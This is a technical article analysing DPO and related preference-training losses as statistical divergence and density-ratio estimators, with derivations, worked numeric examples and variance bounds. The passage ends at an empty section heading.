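# What the statistics of divergence estimators imply for preference-based alignment objectives

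## Preference training and the measurement of divergence

In preference training, usually a late stage of building a language model, developers teach the model which of two answers to a prompt is better. The data is a list of comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and either a human annotator or another language model makes the choice. For several years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses, then tune the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two steps with a single loss, DPO, which needs neither a scoring model nor reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the late-2025 models that still used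 DPO, but considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

Divergence estimation is an older problem from statistics: estimating how far apart two unknown distributions are, using samples from each. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular alignment methods, including RLHF, solve this problem, with preferred responses as one set of samples and less-preferred responses as the other.

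### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how people compare. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% preference and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters. Add ten to the reward of every response to a prompt and the predicted choices stay the same, a freedom that DPO exploits.

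In RLHF developers fit a reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. They then adjust the language model, called the policy and written π, to maximize

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in this case the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

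This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into one, and maximizing it amounts to minimizing the average of log(π / (π_ref e^(r/β))). That would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), repairs this, and since Z does not depend on π the repair has no effect on which policy is best. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the optimum is

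π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 73% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 0.2.

Unfortunately nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible text. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and the second term is the same for every response to a given prompt. It therefore cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

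L_DPO = −E[log σ(m)], with m = β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)),

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward, and m, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution costs no generality under mild assumptions: every reward function has a twin of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Other losses keep the margin and change the function around it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, put DPO in one family with IPO, which uses the square (m − 1)², and SLiC, which uses the hinge max(0, 1 − m).

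At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every margin m is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly soon contribute little. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. This effect is called likelihood displacement.

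### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Write P for the distribution of chosen responses and Q for that of rejected ones. The density ratio R(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is how much likelier a response is among the chosen than among the rejected. If R is 1 everywhere the two distributions are identical, and an f-divergence is a way of averaging how far R strays from 1:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = E_Q[f(R)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different members of the family, three of which matter here: KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) and total variation (TV).

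Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and A makes up 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones. Then R is 9 for A and 1/9 for B. For KL, the average over Q is 0.1 × 9 log 9 + 0.9 × (1/9) log(1/9) = 0.8 log 9, or 1.758 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table gives all three divergences for this case and for a more lopsided one, where A makes up 99% of chosen responses and 1% of rejected ones.

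| Divergence | f(u) | 90% against 10% | 99% against 1% | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | u log u | 1.758 nats | 4.503 nats | none |
| JS | ½ (u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)) | 0.368 nats | 0.637 nats | log 2, about 0.693 nats |
| TV | half the distance from u to 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 |

KL keeps growing as the distributions separate, and it is infinite if some chosen response could never appear among the rejected. JS and TV flatten out near a ceiling, which is called saturation. (A warning about factors of two: the JS function that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, list in their table lacks the ½ and yields 0.736 for the first case. Papers on alignment often use the same version.)

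The definition is useless as it stands to someone who has only samples, because it contains R and nobody knows R. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, built their estimators on a way round this. (They write the ratio the other way up, as Q/P averaged over P; the version here follows Nowozin and colleagues.) Every convex function has a conjugate, f*(t) = sup_u {ut − f(u)}, the largest gap between the line ut and the curve f(u). For the functions in question, taking the conjugate twice returns the original, so

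f(u) = sup_t {tu − f*(t)}.

Geometrically, a convex curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie below it. Now put u = R(y), and for each response choose some number t = T(y), not necessarily the best one. Then f(R) ≥ T·R − f*(T). Average both sides over Q. Since Q × R is just P, the unknown ratio disappears from the right-hand side, and what is left is

D_f(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)].

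The two sides are equal for the best possible T, which gives the variational formula D_f = sup_T {E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)]}, where T is called the critic. The first term is an average over chosen responses and the second is an average over rejected ones, so samples are enough to estimate both, and one can train a neural network as the critic by maximizing the expression. The best critic is T* = f′(R), the slope of f at the density ratio R. For KL, this slope is 1 + log R. Finding the best critic therefore also gives the density ratio, which matters more for preference training than the divergence itself.

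KL has a second formula of this kind, the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound:

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T].

Equality holds when T is log R plus any constant. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that for any given critic the DV bound is at least as tight as the general formula for KL. In the two-response example, the critic T = 1 + ½ log R gives 1.279 nats in the general formula and 1.390 in the DV bound, against a true value of 1.758. However, because the DV bound takes the logarithm of an average, its gradients from small batches are biased, unlike those of the general formula. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by smoothing the gradient's denominator over many batches.

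### Bias, variance and sample complexity

The DV inequality gives a lower bound on the divergence when its averages are exact. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) describes the sample version, which averages the critic T over N draws from P and subtracts the log of the average of e^T over N draws from Q. Because this only estimates the lower bound, it can exceed the true divergence.

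The two-response example shows this with the perfect critic, T = log R, when the average over P is exact. On the rejected side, e^T is 9 for A and 1/9 for B, and its true average is 1. With ten rejected samples, there is a 35% chance that none of them is A. The sample average is then 1/9, and the estimate is 3.96 nats, more than twice the true value. The estimate is correct if exactly one of the ten samples is A, but falls to 1.12 nats if two are.

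Over all possible draws, the estimate averages 2.33 nats, which is 0.57 too high. This systematic error is the bias. The variance measures the scatter from one draw to the next, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.23 nats here. With a hundred rejected samples, the bias falls to about 0.04 nats and the standard deviation to about 0.3. These errors occur even though the critic is perfect, because the average over Q depends on a response that is rare among the rejected samples but changes the average a lot when it appears.

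Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to bring the error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Belghazi and colleagues derive the sample complexity of the DV estimate when the critic's parameters and outputs stay within fixed limits. It grows with the number of parameters and with one over the square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times the data. Their theorem covers only the error due to finite samples. A network too small to represent log R adds another error that more data cannot remove, and *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) extends the analysis to include it.

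### Two different divergences

There are two pairs of distributions in preference training, and the literature measures divergences between both.

The chosen–rejected divergence is the distance between P and Q. It is a property of the dataset, so training does not change it if the dataset is fixed. No one can compute it directly, because P and Q are known only through samples. Each prompt usually has only one or two responses, so a critic can learn the ratio between P and Q only by generalizing across prompts.

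The policy–reference divergence measures how far π is from π_ref, and is the term weighted by β in the RLHF objective. It is zero when training starts and normally grows. Both models assign a computable probability to any response, so one can estimate the divergence without a critic by averaging log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. The estimate still has variance, but it avoids the hard part of the statisticians' problem, which is that the ratio is unknown.

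The policy–reference KL and the chosen–rejected KL are easy to confuse because β log(π/π_ref) appears in both. It is β times the log ratio of the policy to the reference, and a preference loss uses it as the critic for the chosen and rejected distributions. If this implicit reward serves as T in the DV bound and is trained to the optimum, it equals log R plus a constant, where R is the chosen-to-rejected density ratio. The policy is then proportional to π_ref × R^(1/β). In the two-response example, with an evenly split reference policy, the policy is 0.088 nats from the reference at β = 5 and 0.627 nats at β = 1. The chosen–rejected KL is 1.758 nats in both cases.

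Papers that "change the divergence" may therefore be doing unrelated things. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) replaces the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), often called reverse KL, with other divergences, and reports that reverse KL typically aligns best but reduces the variety of the model's output. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also works on the divergence between policy and reference, using chi-squared. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the usual KL penalty and varies the divergence between preferred and less-preferred responses (P and Q). The curves that show quality rising and then falling during training plot it against policy–reference KL, whereas the best-known limits on estimation concern distributions like P and Q, so any connection between the curves and the limits needs a separate argument.

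The size of the chosen–rejected divergence also varies widely. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) models the candidate responses to a prompt as independent draws from one distribution, ranked without error by a hidden utility. With two candidates, its formula gives R(y) = F/(1 − F), where F is the share of responses that y beats. Integrating gives a KL of exactly 1 nat, a JS of 0.193 nats and a TV of 0.5 for any task and any utility. Random label errors only lower these values. In a dataset that pairs refusals with compliant answers to harmful requests, however, the two kinds of text hardly overlap, and the KL can reach many nats.

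### Whether the defects carry over

That range matters because the known defects are worst when the divergence is large. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed that, under some conditions, the variance of estimators such as Belghazi and colleagues' can grow exponentially with the quantity they estimate. If DPO and its relatives are estimators of the same kind, they may have the same problem, especially on safety data.

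Papers differ in how they connect preference losses to divergences. The 2026 paper on rankings by Haldar and colleagues matches three losses to standard divergences, with KTO corresponding to total variation, BCO to Jensen-Shannon and KLDO to KL. DPO is not one of the three. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* interprets both RLHF and DPO through the Donsker-Varadhan bound. An exponential variance result proved for KL need not apply to losses such as KTO and BCO, whose divergences are bounded above.

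A statistician uses the formula to estimate a divergence and discards the critic, whereas a developer keeps the critic, which is the trained policy, and ignores the estimate. Preference training can therefore face the harder estimation problem, because the critic represents a density ratio, and the ratio can be harder to estimate than the divergence. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently smooth density ratios, their error in estimating KL shrinks like n^(−1/2) in the number of samples n, while their error in estimating the ratio shrinks more slowly, at a rate that can be close to n^(−1/4). Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the data for KL and up to about ten thousand times for the ratio. But those are rates for the best estimator over a broad class of functions, and a language model that starts from a good reference policy is hardly a generic function, so the rates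 alone don't settle whether a preference loss that estimates a divergence inherits the known defects of such estimates.

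## Proofs that preference losses estimate divergences

The variational formula turns any critic into a lower bound on a divergence, so a loss estimates a divergence if minimizing it amounts to searching for the best critic. In their 2025 paper, Haldar and colleagues applied this to preference training by building the critic out of the policy's implicit reward. Their general loss, which Haldar and colleagues restate in their 2026 paper on f-GRPO, is

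L(π) = −E_P[g(r)] + E_Q[f*(g(r))], with r = β log(π/π_ref).

This is the variational formula with its sign reversed and T = g(r). The increasing function g, called the link, is needed because an implicit reward can be any number, but some divergences restrict the values a critic can take. If the policy can represent the best critic, the minimum loss is −D_f(P ‖ Q), attained when g(r) = f′(R).

### KTO, BCO and KLDO

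KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) and BCO (binary classifier optimization) are older methods that learn from good and bad responses, which need not come in pairs. Haldar and colleagues built the KLDO loss. Checking that these three losses match total variation, Jensen–Shannon and KL, respectively, takes only a line or two each.

KTO subtracts a reference point z from the implicit reward and passes the result through the logistic function. With equal weight on good and bad responses, its loss is

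E_P[1 − σ(r − z)] + E_Q[σ(r − z)] = 1 − (E_P[σ(r − z)] − E_Q[σ(r − z)]).

Total variation (TV) is the largest possible difference between a function's average over P and its average over Q, among functions with values between 0 and 1. The minimum is therefore 1 − TV.

BCO trains a classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses, with the loss −E_P[log σ(r − δ)] − E_Q[log σ(δ − r)], where δ is a shift. The optimal classifier gives a response probability P/(P + Q) of being chosen, so r − δ = log R. Substituting this into the loss gives its minimum, ln 4 − 2 JS. The KLDO loss is the negative of the DV bound, −E_P[r] + log E_Q[e^r], so its minimum is −KL.

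The table applies these results to the earlier example, in which response A makes up 90% of chosen and 10% of rejected responses. The score in the last column is the implicit reward, minus z or δ where either applies.

| Loss | Minimum | Value in the example | Best score for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 1 − TV | 0.2 | +∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 |
| BCO | ln 4 − 2 JS | 0.650 | log R |
| KLDO | −KL | −1.758 | log R plus a constant |

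The best scores determine the best policy, which is proportional to π_ref × exp(score/β). For BCO and KLDO that is π_ref × R^(1/β). KTO's best policy puts all its probability on responses that are more likely among the chosen than among the rejected (R > 1). The loss does not determine how to divide the probability among these responses, so one with R = 1.1 is as good as one with R = 100.

Haldar and colleagues list further cases. Reverse KL leads to log R again. The squared Hellinger distance leads to ½ log R, which has the same effect as doubling β, and Pearson's chi-squared to 2(R − 1), which in the example gives A a score of 16 and B one of −1.8. (Their link for total variation covers only half the range that the critic may use, so the loss as printed bottoms out at −TV/2. This rescales the loss and does no other harm.)

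So KL, reverse KL and JS have the same ideal policy, although only JS is bounded. If experiments find that these losses produce different models, the cause must be something the theorem leaves out, such as limited data, imperfect optimization or the normalization problem described below. Haldar and colleagues similarly concede in their paper on rankings that the theory describes the population optimum, and that training on finite data can depend a lot on the choice of divergence.

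### What the proofs assume

The theorems concern the global minimum of the loss when P and Q are the true distributions. A real dataset is a finite sample, and long responses almost never repeat, so the chosen and rejected responses in the sample do not overlap. An unrestricted critic can then separate them perfectly. The KTO and BCO losses fall to zero, the KLDO loss falls without limit, and the estimated divergence is the largest possible regardless of the true divergence. The training loss is informative about P and Q only because factors absent from the proofs, such as early stopping and the network's tendency to treat similar responses alike, prevent this separation.

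Something similar happens even with unlimited data if some responses appear only as the chosen one, as refusals do when they are always preferred. R is infinite for those responses. Haldar and colleagues choose their links so that the best implicit reward is infinite there too, even for JS and total variation, which are bounded divergences.

The remaining assumption is that the policy can represent the best critic. Here there is a difficulty that a larger network cannot fix, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Since π = π_ref e^(r/β), every policy satisfies

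E_{π_ref}[e^(r/β)] = 1 for each prompt.

Implicit rewards are therefore constrained. For example, if a class of responses makes up half of the reference policy's output, their average implicit reward, weighted by the reference policy, is at most β log 2, or about 0.07 at the common setting β = 0.1.

Haldar and colleagues write the optimal policy with a proportionality sign, which hides a problem caused by normalization. Dividing by the normalizer Z(x) = E_{π_ref}[e^(s/β)], where s is the ideal score, subtracts β log Z(x) from every implicit reward for prompt x. The implicit reward is then no longer the ideal critic unless the shift leaves the loss unchanged.

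In the two-response example with an evenly split reference policy, the JS version of the general loss has no shift δ and requires implicit rewards of +2.20 for A and −2.20 for B. At β = 0.1, the reward of A cannot exceed 0.07. Under the best available policy, the reward of B is still −2.20, and the JS estimate implied by the loss is 0.198 nats, while the true value is 0.368. The margin between the two responses is 2.27, about half of the ideal 4.39, so the formula for the optimal policy also fails.

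BCO's own version avoids this problem in this example because its δ, a running average of the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses, equals the required shift. But BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset, while β log Z(x) varies by prompt, so in general the correction is only partial. KLDO has the same limitation, because adding a constant to the rewards leaves the DV bound unchanged only if the constant is the same for all prompts.

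KTO does worse. Its z estimates β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which is the average implicit reward r of the policy's own responses. The average of r − z over those responses is therefore about zero, and if the policy almost always produces A, then σ(r − z) for A is about ½ when it should be 1. In the example, at β = 0.1, the loss cannot fall below 0.6, although the theorem gives a minimum of 0.2. It is hard to say how much this matters for real text. Any single long response has a tiny probability under the reference policy, so a network that memorizes it can give it a large reward, and the constraint matters mainly when the policy generalizes.

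DPO does not have this problem, because the normalizer cancels in the margin, as it did in the derivation of the loss. Every difference of scores is therefore the margin of some policy.

### Which divergence DPO estimates

The slides by Haldar and colleagues on their 2025 paper refer to a "DPO-induced divergence", and their theorem relates the minimum of the DPO loss to total variation only in terms of growth rates. Considering pairs of responses instead of single responses can give a stronger result.

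Let J be the joint distribution of (chosen, rejected) for a given prompt, and let J′ be the same distribution with the two responses swapped. Imagine a game in which a fair coin decides whether a player sees a pair in its true order or reversed, and the player has to guess which. Suppose the player puts the probability of the true order at σ(m(u, v)), where u is the first response, v the second, and m(u, v) is the score of u minus the score of v. This is BCO's classification problem with J and J′ in place of P and Q, so

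−E_J[log σ(m(u, v))] − E_J′[log(1 − σ(m(u, v)))] ≥ ln 4 − 2 JS(J, J′).

The second term simplifies. Since 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m) and −m(u, v) = m(v, u), it is the average of −log σ(m(v, u)) over J′. Swapping the names of the two responses turns J′ into J, so the second term equals the first. Both are the DPO loss. Dividing by two and rearranging gives

ln 2 − L_DPO ≤ JS(J, J′).

DPO therefore estimates a Jensen–Shannon divergence, but between ordered pairs and their reversals. The bound is tight if the best classifier is available, which requires m = log(J/J′). Since m has to be a difference of scores, the log ratio must be one as well. There are two familiar situations in which it is:

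- If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from P and Q, then J(u, v) = P(u)Q(v), and log(J/J′) = log R(u) − log R(v).
- If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they prefer u to v are e^(r(u) − r(v)), where r is now the hidden reward, and log(J/J′) = r(u) − r(v).

In the first situation, the best policy is π_ref × R^(1/β), as for BCO and KLDO. In the second, the best policy is the RLHF optimum for the hidden reward.

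The two-response example shows the numbers for independent draws. A pair consists of A chosen over B with probability 0.81 and B over A with probability 0.01. In the remaining 18% of pairs the two responses are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2. The best margin of A over B is ln(0.81/0.01) = ln 81 = 4.39, and the minimum loss is

0.18 × ln 2 + 0.81 × ln(82/81) + 0.01 × ln 82 = 0.179.

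The estimate is 0.693 − 0.179 = 0.514 nats, and the maximum possible value is ln 2 = 0.693. The JS divergence between P and Q is 0.368. The divergence between J and J′ is always at least as large as the one between P and Q, because dropping one response from each pair turns J and J′ into P and Q, and discarding information cannot increase a divergence.

The two divergences can differ greatly. In the earlier model of ranking without errors, the JS between chosen and rejected responses is only 0.193 nats. But the true order of every pair is certain, so J and J′ do not overlap, JS(J, J′) is at its maximum, and the best margin is infinite. DPO therefore has no finite solution, even though the chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily. BCO's solution reflects this overlap.

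The opposite failure occurs when preferences are cyclic. Suppose annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with 90% probability, and that the three pairings are equally common. Then JS(J, J′) is 0.368 nats. But no set of scores can represent a cycle, so DPO's loss is lowest when every margin is zero, which gives a loss of ln 2 and an estimate of zero. KTO, BCO and KLDO also give estimates of zero, because each response is chosen as often as it is rejected.

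### The argument that DPO is a Donsker–Varadhan bound

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues instead derive DPO from the DV bound on mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

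They start from two imagined models, π_chosen and π_rejection, which produce the chosen and the rejected responses. Training should raise the mutual information between the policy and π_chosen and lower it between the policy and π_rejection. This is already a peculiar quantity, since two models that answer a prompt separately share no information beyond the prompt itself. They then apply the DV bound,

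I ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_marginals[e^T],

where the second average pairs the policy's output with an unrelated output of π_chosen.

The next step replaces π_chosen in the second term with twice the even mixture of π_chosen and π_rejection. This is legitimate, because no response can be more than twice as likely under π_chosen as under the mixture, and so the bound becomes looser but stays valid. Estimating the mixture from M chosen and N rejected samples gives

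log( e^(T_c) / (average of e^(T_c) + average of e^(T_r)) ),

where T_c and T_r are the critic's values for chosen and rejected responses. With one sample of each, this is log σ(T_c − T_r), which has the form of the DPO objective.

The expression is also never positive, and mutual information is never negative, so the lower bound is always true but uninformative. Adding ln 2 fixes this and gives the InfoNCE bound with two candidates. InfoNCE is a standard loss for learning representations, in which a critic picks the true partner of an item out of K candidates. The estimate of mutual information is log K minus the classification loss. With K = 2, this is ln 2 − L_DPO, the same expression as in the bound on JS(J, J′).

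With a single rejected sample, the log of the average in the DV bound is just T_r, so the estimate is the margin, T_c − T_r, which training could increase without limit. DPO's log σ instead flattens out as the margin grows, because the mixture step also puts the chosen response in the denominator.

In the final step, Lv and colleagues restrict the critic to log ratios, log(π/π_chosen) for the chosen response and log(π/π_rejection) for the rejected one. They then write down DPO, which replaces both denominators with π_ref and multiplies the log ratios by β. Nothing in the earlier steps justifies this replacement. Choosing T = β log(π/π_ref) from the start would avoid it, since any critic gives a valid bound. But the policy would then be the critic instead of one of the two variables, so the bound could not be about information that the policy shares with π_chosen.

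The connection is nevertheless partly right. *ML-PWS* (2025), a paper on estimating mutual information between time series, traces both InfoNCE and Belghazi and colleagues' estimator to the DV inequality. And if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, ln 2 − L_DPO is a lower bound on KL(P ‖ Q) as well as on JS(J, J′). The bound on KL is loose. In the example it is 0.514 nats, while the true KL is 1.758, and it cannot exceed 0.693 for any data. The estimators are also not interchangeable, despite their shared origin. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) lists InfoNCE, DV and a Jensen–Shannon estimator as separate bounds that trade off tightness, stability and ease of optimization differently.

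Using the preference label is a cleaner way to bring in mutual information. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the mutual information, given the prompt, between a response and the binary label marking it as preferred or not, and also derives a pairwise contrastive loss through InfoNCE. With equal numbers of each label, this mutual information equals JS(P, Q), BCO's divergence. The counterpart for DPO is the mutual information between an ordered pair and the coin flip that decided its order, which equals JS(J, J′). This explains the ceiling, since a comparison can provide at most one bit, or ln 2 nats.

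### Saturation or variance

The two groups find different faults in DPO. Haldar and colleagues find that its divergence follows an S-shaped curve that is flat when the two distributions are far apart, and they use this to explain why DPO does badly on safety data. Lv and colleagues say that DPO inherits the high variance of the DV estimator. They also say that the estimate cannot exceed log K, but that limit applies to InfoNCE, not the DV bound.

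The derivation supports the first diagnosis. DPO's estimate reaches 74% of its ceiling in the 90-against-10 example and 98% in the 99-against-1 example. Between the two, the best margin more than doubles, from 4.39 to 9.19, but the estimate rises only from 0.514 to 0.678 nats. BCO's divergence reaches 53% and 92% of the same ceiling, so DPO saturates earlier.

Still, total variation also saturates, reaching 80% and 98% of its maximum in the two examples. By this measure KTO has no advantage over DPO, whereas Haldar and colleagues rank DPO as the less sensitive of the two.

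Estimating a divergence does not in itself give the DPO loss high variance. ln 2 − L_DPO is a plain average over pairs, without the log of an average that causes problems in the DV estimate, so small batches give unbiased gradients. At the best margin, the variance of the loss on a single pair is below 0.57 for any P and Q, however large the divergence. This is because a pair has a very large loss only when the classifier is very confident and wrong, which is very rare if the classifier is correctly calibrated.

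In the 90-against-10 example, the standard deviation is 0.50 per pair, or 0.16 for an average over ten pairs. With ten rejected samples, the DV estimate had a standard deviation of 1.23. The comparison is slightly unfair because the quantity being estimated is larger for DV, 1.758 against 0.514, but the DV estimate's relative error is also much larger.

Away from the best margin, the loss can still be large on misordered pairs, but it grows only linearly, and its derivative with respect to the margin never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Training can still be unstable for other reasons, since the margin depends on the network's parameters through sums over hundreds of tokens. As evidence, Lv and colleagues offer a simulation that compares the gradients of a DV and a Jensen–Shannon estimator on correlated Gaussian variables. This tests the estimators, so it is evidence about DPO only if DPO is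 one of them.

A later version of their paper, submitted to ICLR 2026, adds two theorems about "starvation", in which the gradient of the DV estimate hardly affects a response that the policy almost never produces. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own training data. The argument does not apply to DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset and weights each pair by σ(−m), however rarely the policy would produce either response.

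Lv and colleagues describe their proposed replacement, MIO, as a switch from the DV bound to a Jensen–Shannon estimator. By the derivation above, DPO was already a Jensen–Shannon estimate, and MIO changes the pair of distributions. Its loss contrasts chosen responses with an even mixture of chosen and rejected ones, so its ideal implicit reward (at β = 1) is log(2R/(R + 1)), which cannot exceed ln 2. This limit, which DPO's ideal margin lacks, explains the self-limiting gradient that Lv and colleagues prove for MIO. If MIO does behave better, the limit is a more likely explanation than lower variance.

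### The density ratio as the target

Another line of work sets the divergence aside and starts from the margin, which is what a developer keeps. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) treats DPO as a way of estimating a likelihood ratio. On the data side is the ratio J/J′, the odds that annotators prefer the first response of a pair to the second, and on the model side is e^m. If the two match everywhere, then

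π(u)/π(v) = (π_ref(u)/π_ref(v)) × (J(u, v)/J′(u, v))^(1/β).

The reference policy and the preference data fix everything on the right-hand side. The ratios for all pairs of responses determine the whole policy, because its probabilities must sum to one. As the paper's abstract emphasizes, this needs neither a reward model nor the normalizer Z.

It remains to say what counts as a good match. A Bregman divergence measures the error of an estimate b of a number a as

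B_h(a, b) = h(a) − h(b) − h′(b)(a − b),

where h is a convex function. This is the height of the curve at a above the tangent line drawn at b, so it is zero when b = a and positive otherwise. Averaging it over J′, with the true ratio as a and e^m as b, gives a loss for the whole dataset. The true ratio is unknown, but it appears in only two places. The term h(a) does not depend on the policy, and the term h′(b)a becomes an average over J, because J′ times the ratio is J. Samples are therefore enough, by the same cancellation that makes the variational formula work.

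In fact the two approaches share one equation. Setting f = h and T = h′(e^m) in the variational formula and collecting terms gives

D_h(J ‖ J′) − (E_J[T] − E_J′[h*(T)]) = E_J′[B_h(J/J′, e^m)].

The gap between the divergence and its estimate is the Bregman error of the estimated ratio. For DPO, the loss is therefore a constant, ln 2 − JS(J, J′), plus this error (with h scaled to match). Training can only reduce the error, and the loss equals the constant when the ratio is correct.

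The choice of h determines which errors the loss penalizes most. The logistic choice gives DPO. Two older statistical methods are KLIEP, which fits the ratio by a KL criterion, and LSIF, which fits it by least squares. The 2025 paper's general method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), includes a new family, the scaled Basu's power divergence. *BSO* (2026), which applies the ratio view to safety training, describes that family as interpolating between KLIEP and LSIF and changing how much weight each pair gets in the gradient. All members have the same target, so with unlimited data and a perfect model they would produce the same policy. In the general loss of Haldar and colleagues, by contrast, moving from KL to chi-squared also changes the ideal policy.

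Some related methods estimate other ratios. *DDRO* (2025) uses unpaired data to fit the ratio between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred responses, R = P/Q, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any other model of human choice. It is similar to BCO and KLDO in that respect. *TokenRatio* (2026) extends ratio matching from whole responses to individual tokens.

The ratio view also makes it easier to see that a policy can have a low DPO loss and still get the odds of A over B badly wrong. In the two-response example, a policy with half the right margin has a loss of 0.233, compared with the minimum of 0.179. Its estimate of the divergence is 0.460 nats, 89% of the true value, but it puts the odds at 9 to 1 when the data imply 81 to 1. A policy with twice the right margin puts the odds at 6,561 to 1, and its loss is 0.213, which is 0.034 above the minimum. Dividing the margin by β magnifies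 such errors in the policy. At β = 0.1, a margin that is too large by 4.39 multiplies the policy's odds by e^43.9.

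## Proofs and simulations on the limits of divergence estimates

How likely such errors are depends on how accurately we can estimate a divergence or density ratio from samples. Statisticians have proved limits on the variance of divergence estimates, on the values anyone can guarantee from samples, and on the bias of a popular low-variance alternative. In each case, the number of samples needed grows roughly as e^KL.

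As an extreme example, suppose every chosen response is A, but only one in 22,026 rejected responses is A. The density ratio R is then 22,026 for A and zero for everything else, and the KL divergence is ln 22,026, or 10 nats.

### Variance

Song and Ermon analyzed the DV estimate and the estimate from the general variational formula for KL. With a perfect critic, both depend on the average of R over n rejected samples. The general formula subtracts this average and DV subtracts its logarithm. The true average is 1, and the theorem concerns how far the sample average scatters around it:

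Var(average of R) ≥ (e^KL − 1)/n.

The proof starts with the variance of R for a single rejected response, which is E_Q[R²] − 1. This equals E_P[R] − 1 because Q × R = P. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so E_P[R] is at least e^(E_P[log R]), which is e^KL. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n.

For a divergence of 10 nats and 1,000 samples, the lower bound on the variance is 22, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 nats would take at least 2.2 million samples, and each additional nat of divergence multiplies that minimum by 2.7.

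In the example the bound is exact. With 1,000 rejected samples, there is a 96% chance that none of them is A, in which case the general formula gives 11 nats. If exactly one is A, it gives −11 nats. So the estimate can look stable over many runs, and nearly all its variance comes from the rare runs in which A appears.

For the DV estimate, Song and Ermon proved the same bound only in the limit of large n, where the error in the average is small enough for the logarithm to be almost linear. At 1,000 samples, the figure of 22 is therefore proved for the general formula but only indicative for DV. In the example, the DV estimate is ln(n/k), where k is the number of rejected samples that are A. It is infinite if k is zero and, with 1,000 samples, 6.9 nats if k is one.

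The theorem also assumes the optimal critic. A worse critic can have a lower variance, but its bound is then loose.

### The largest divergence that samples can certify

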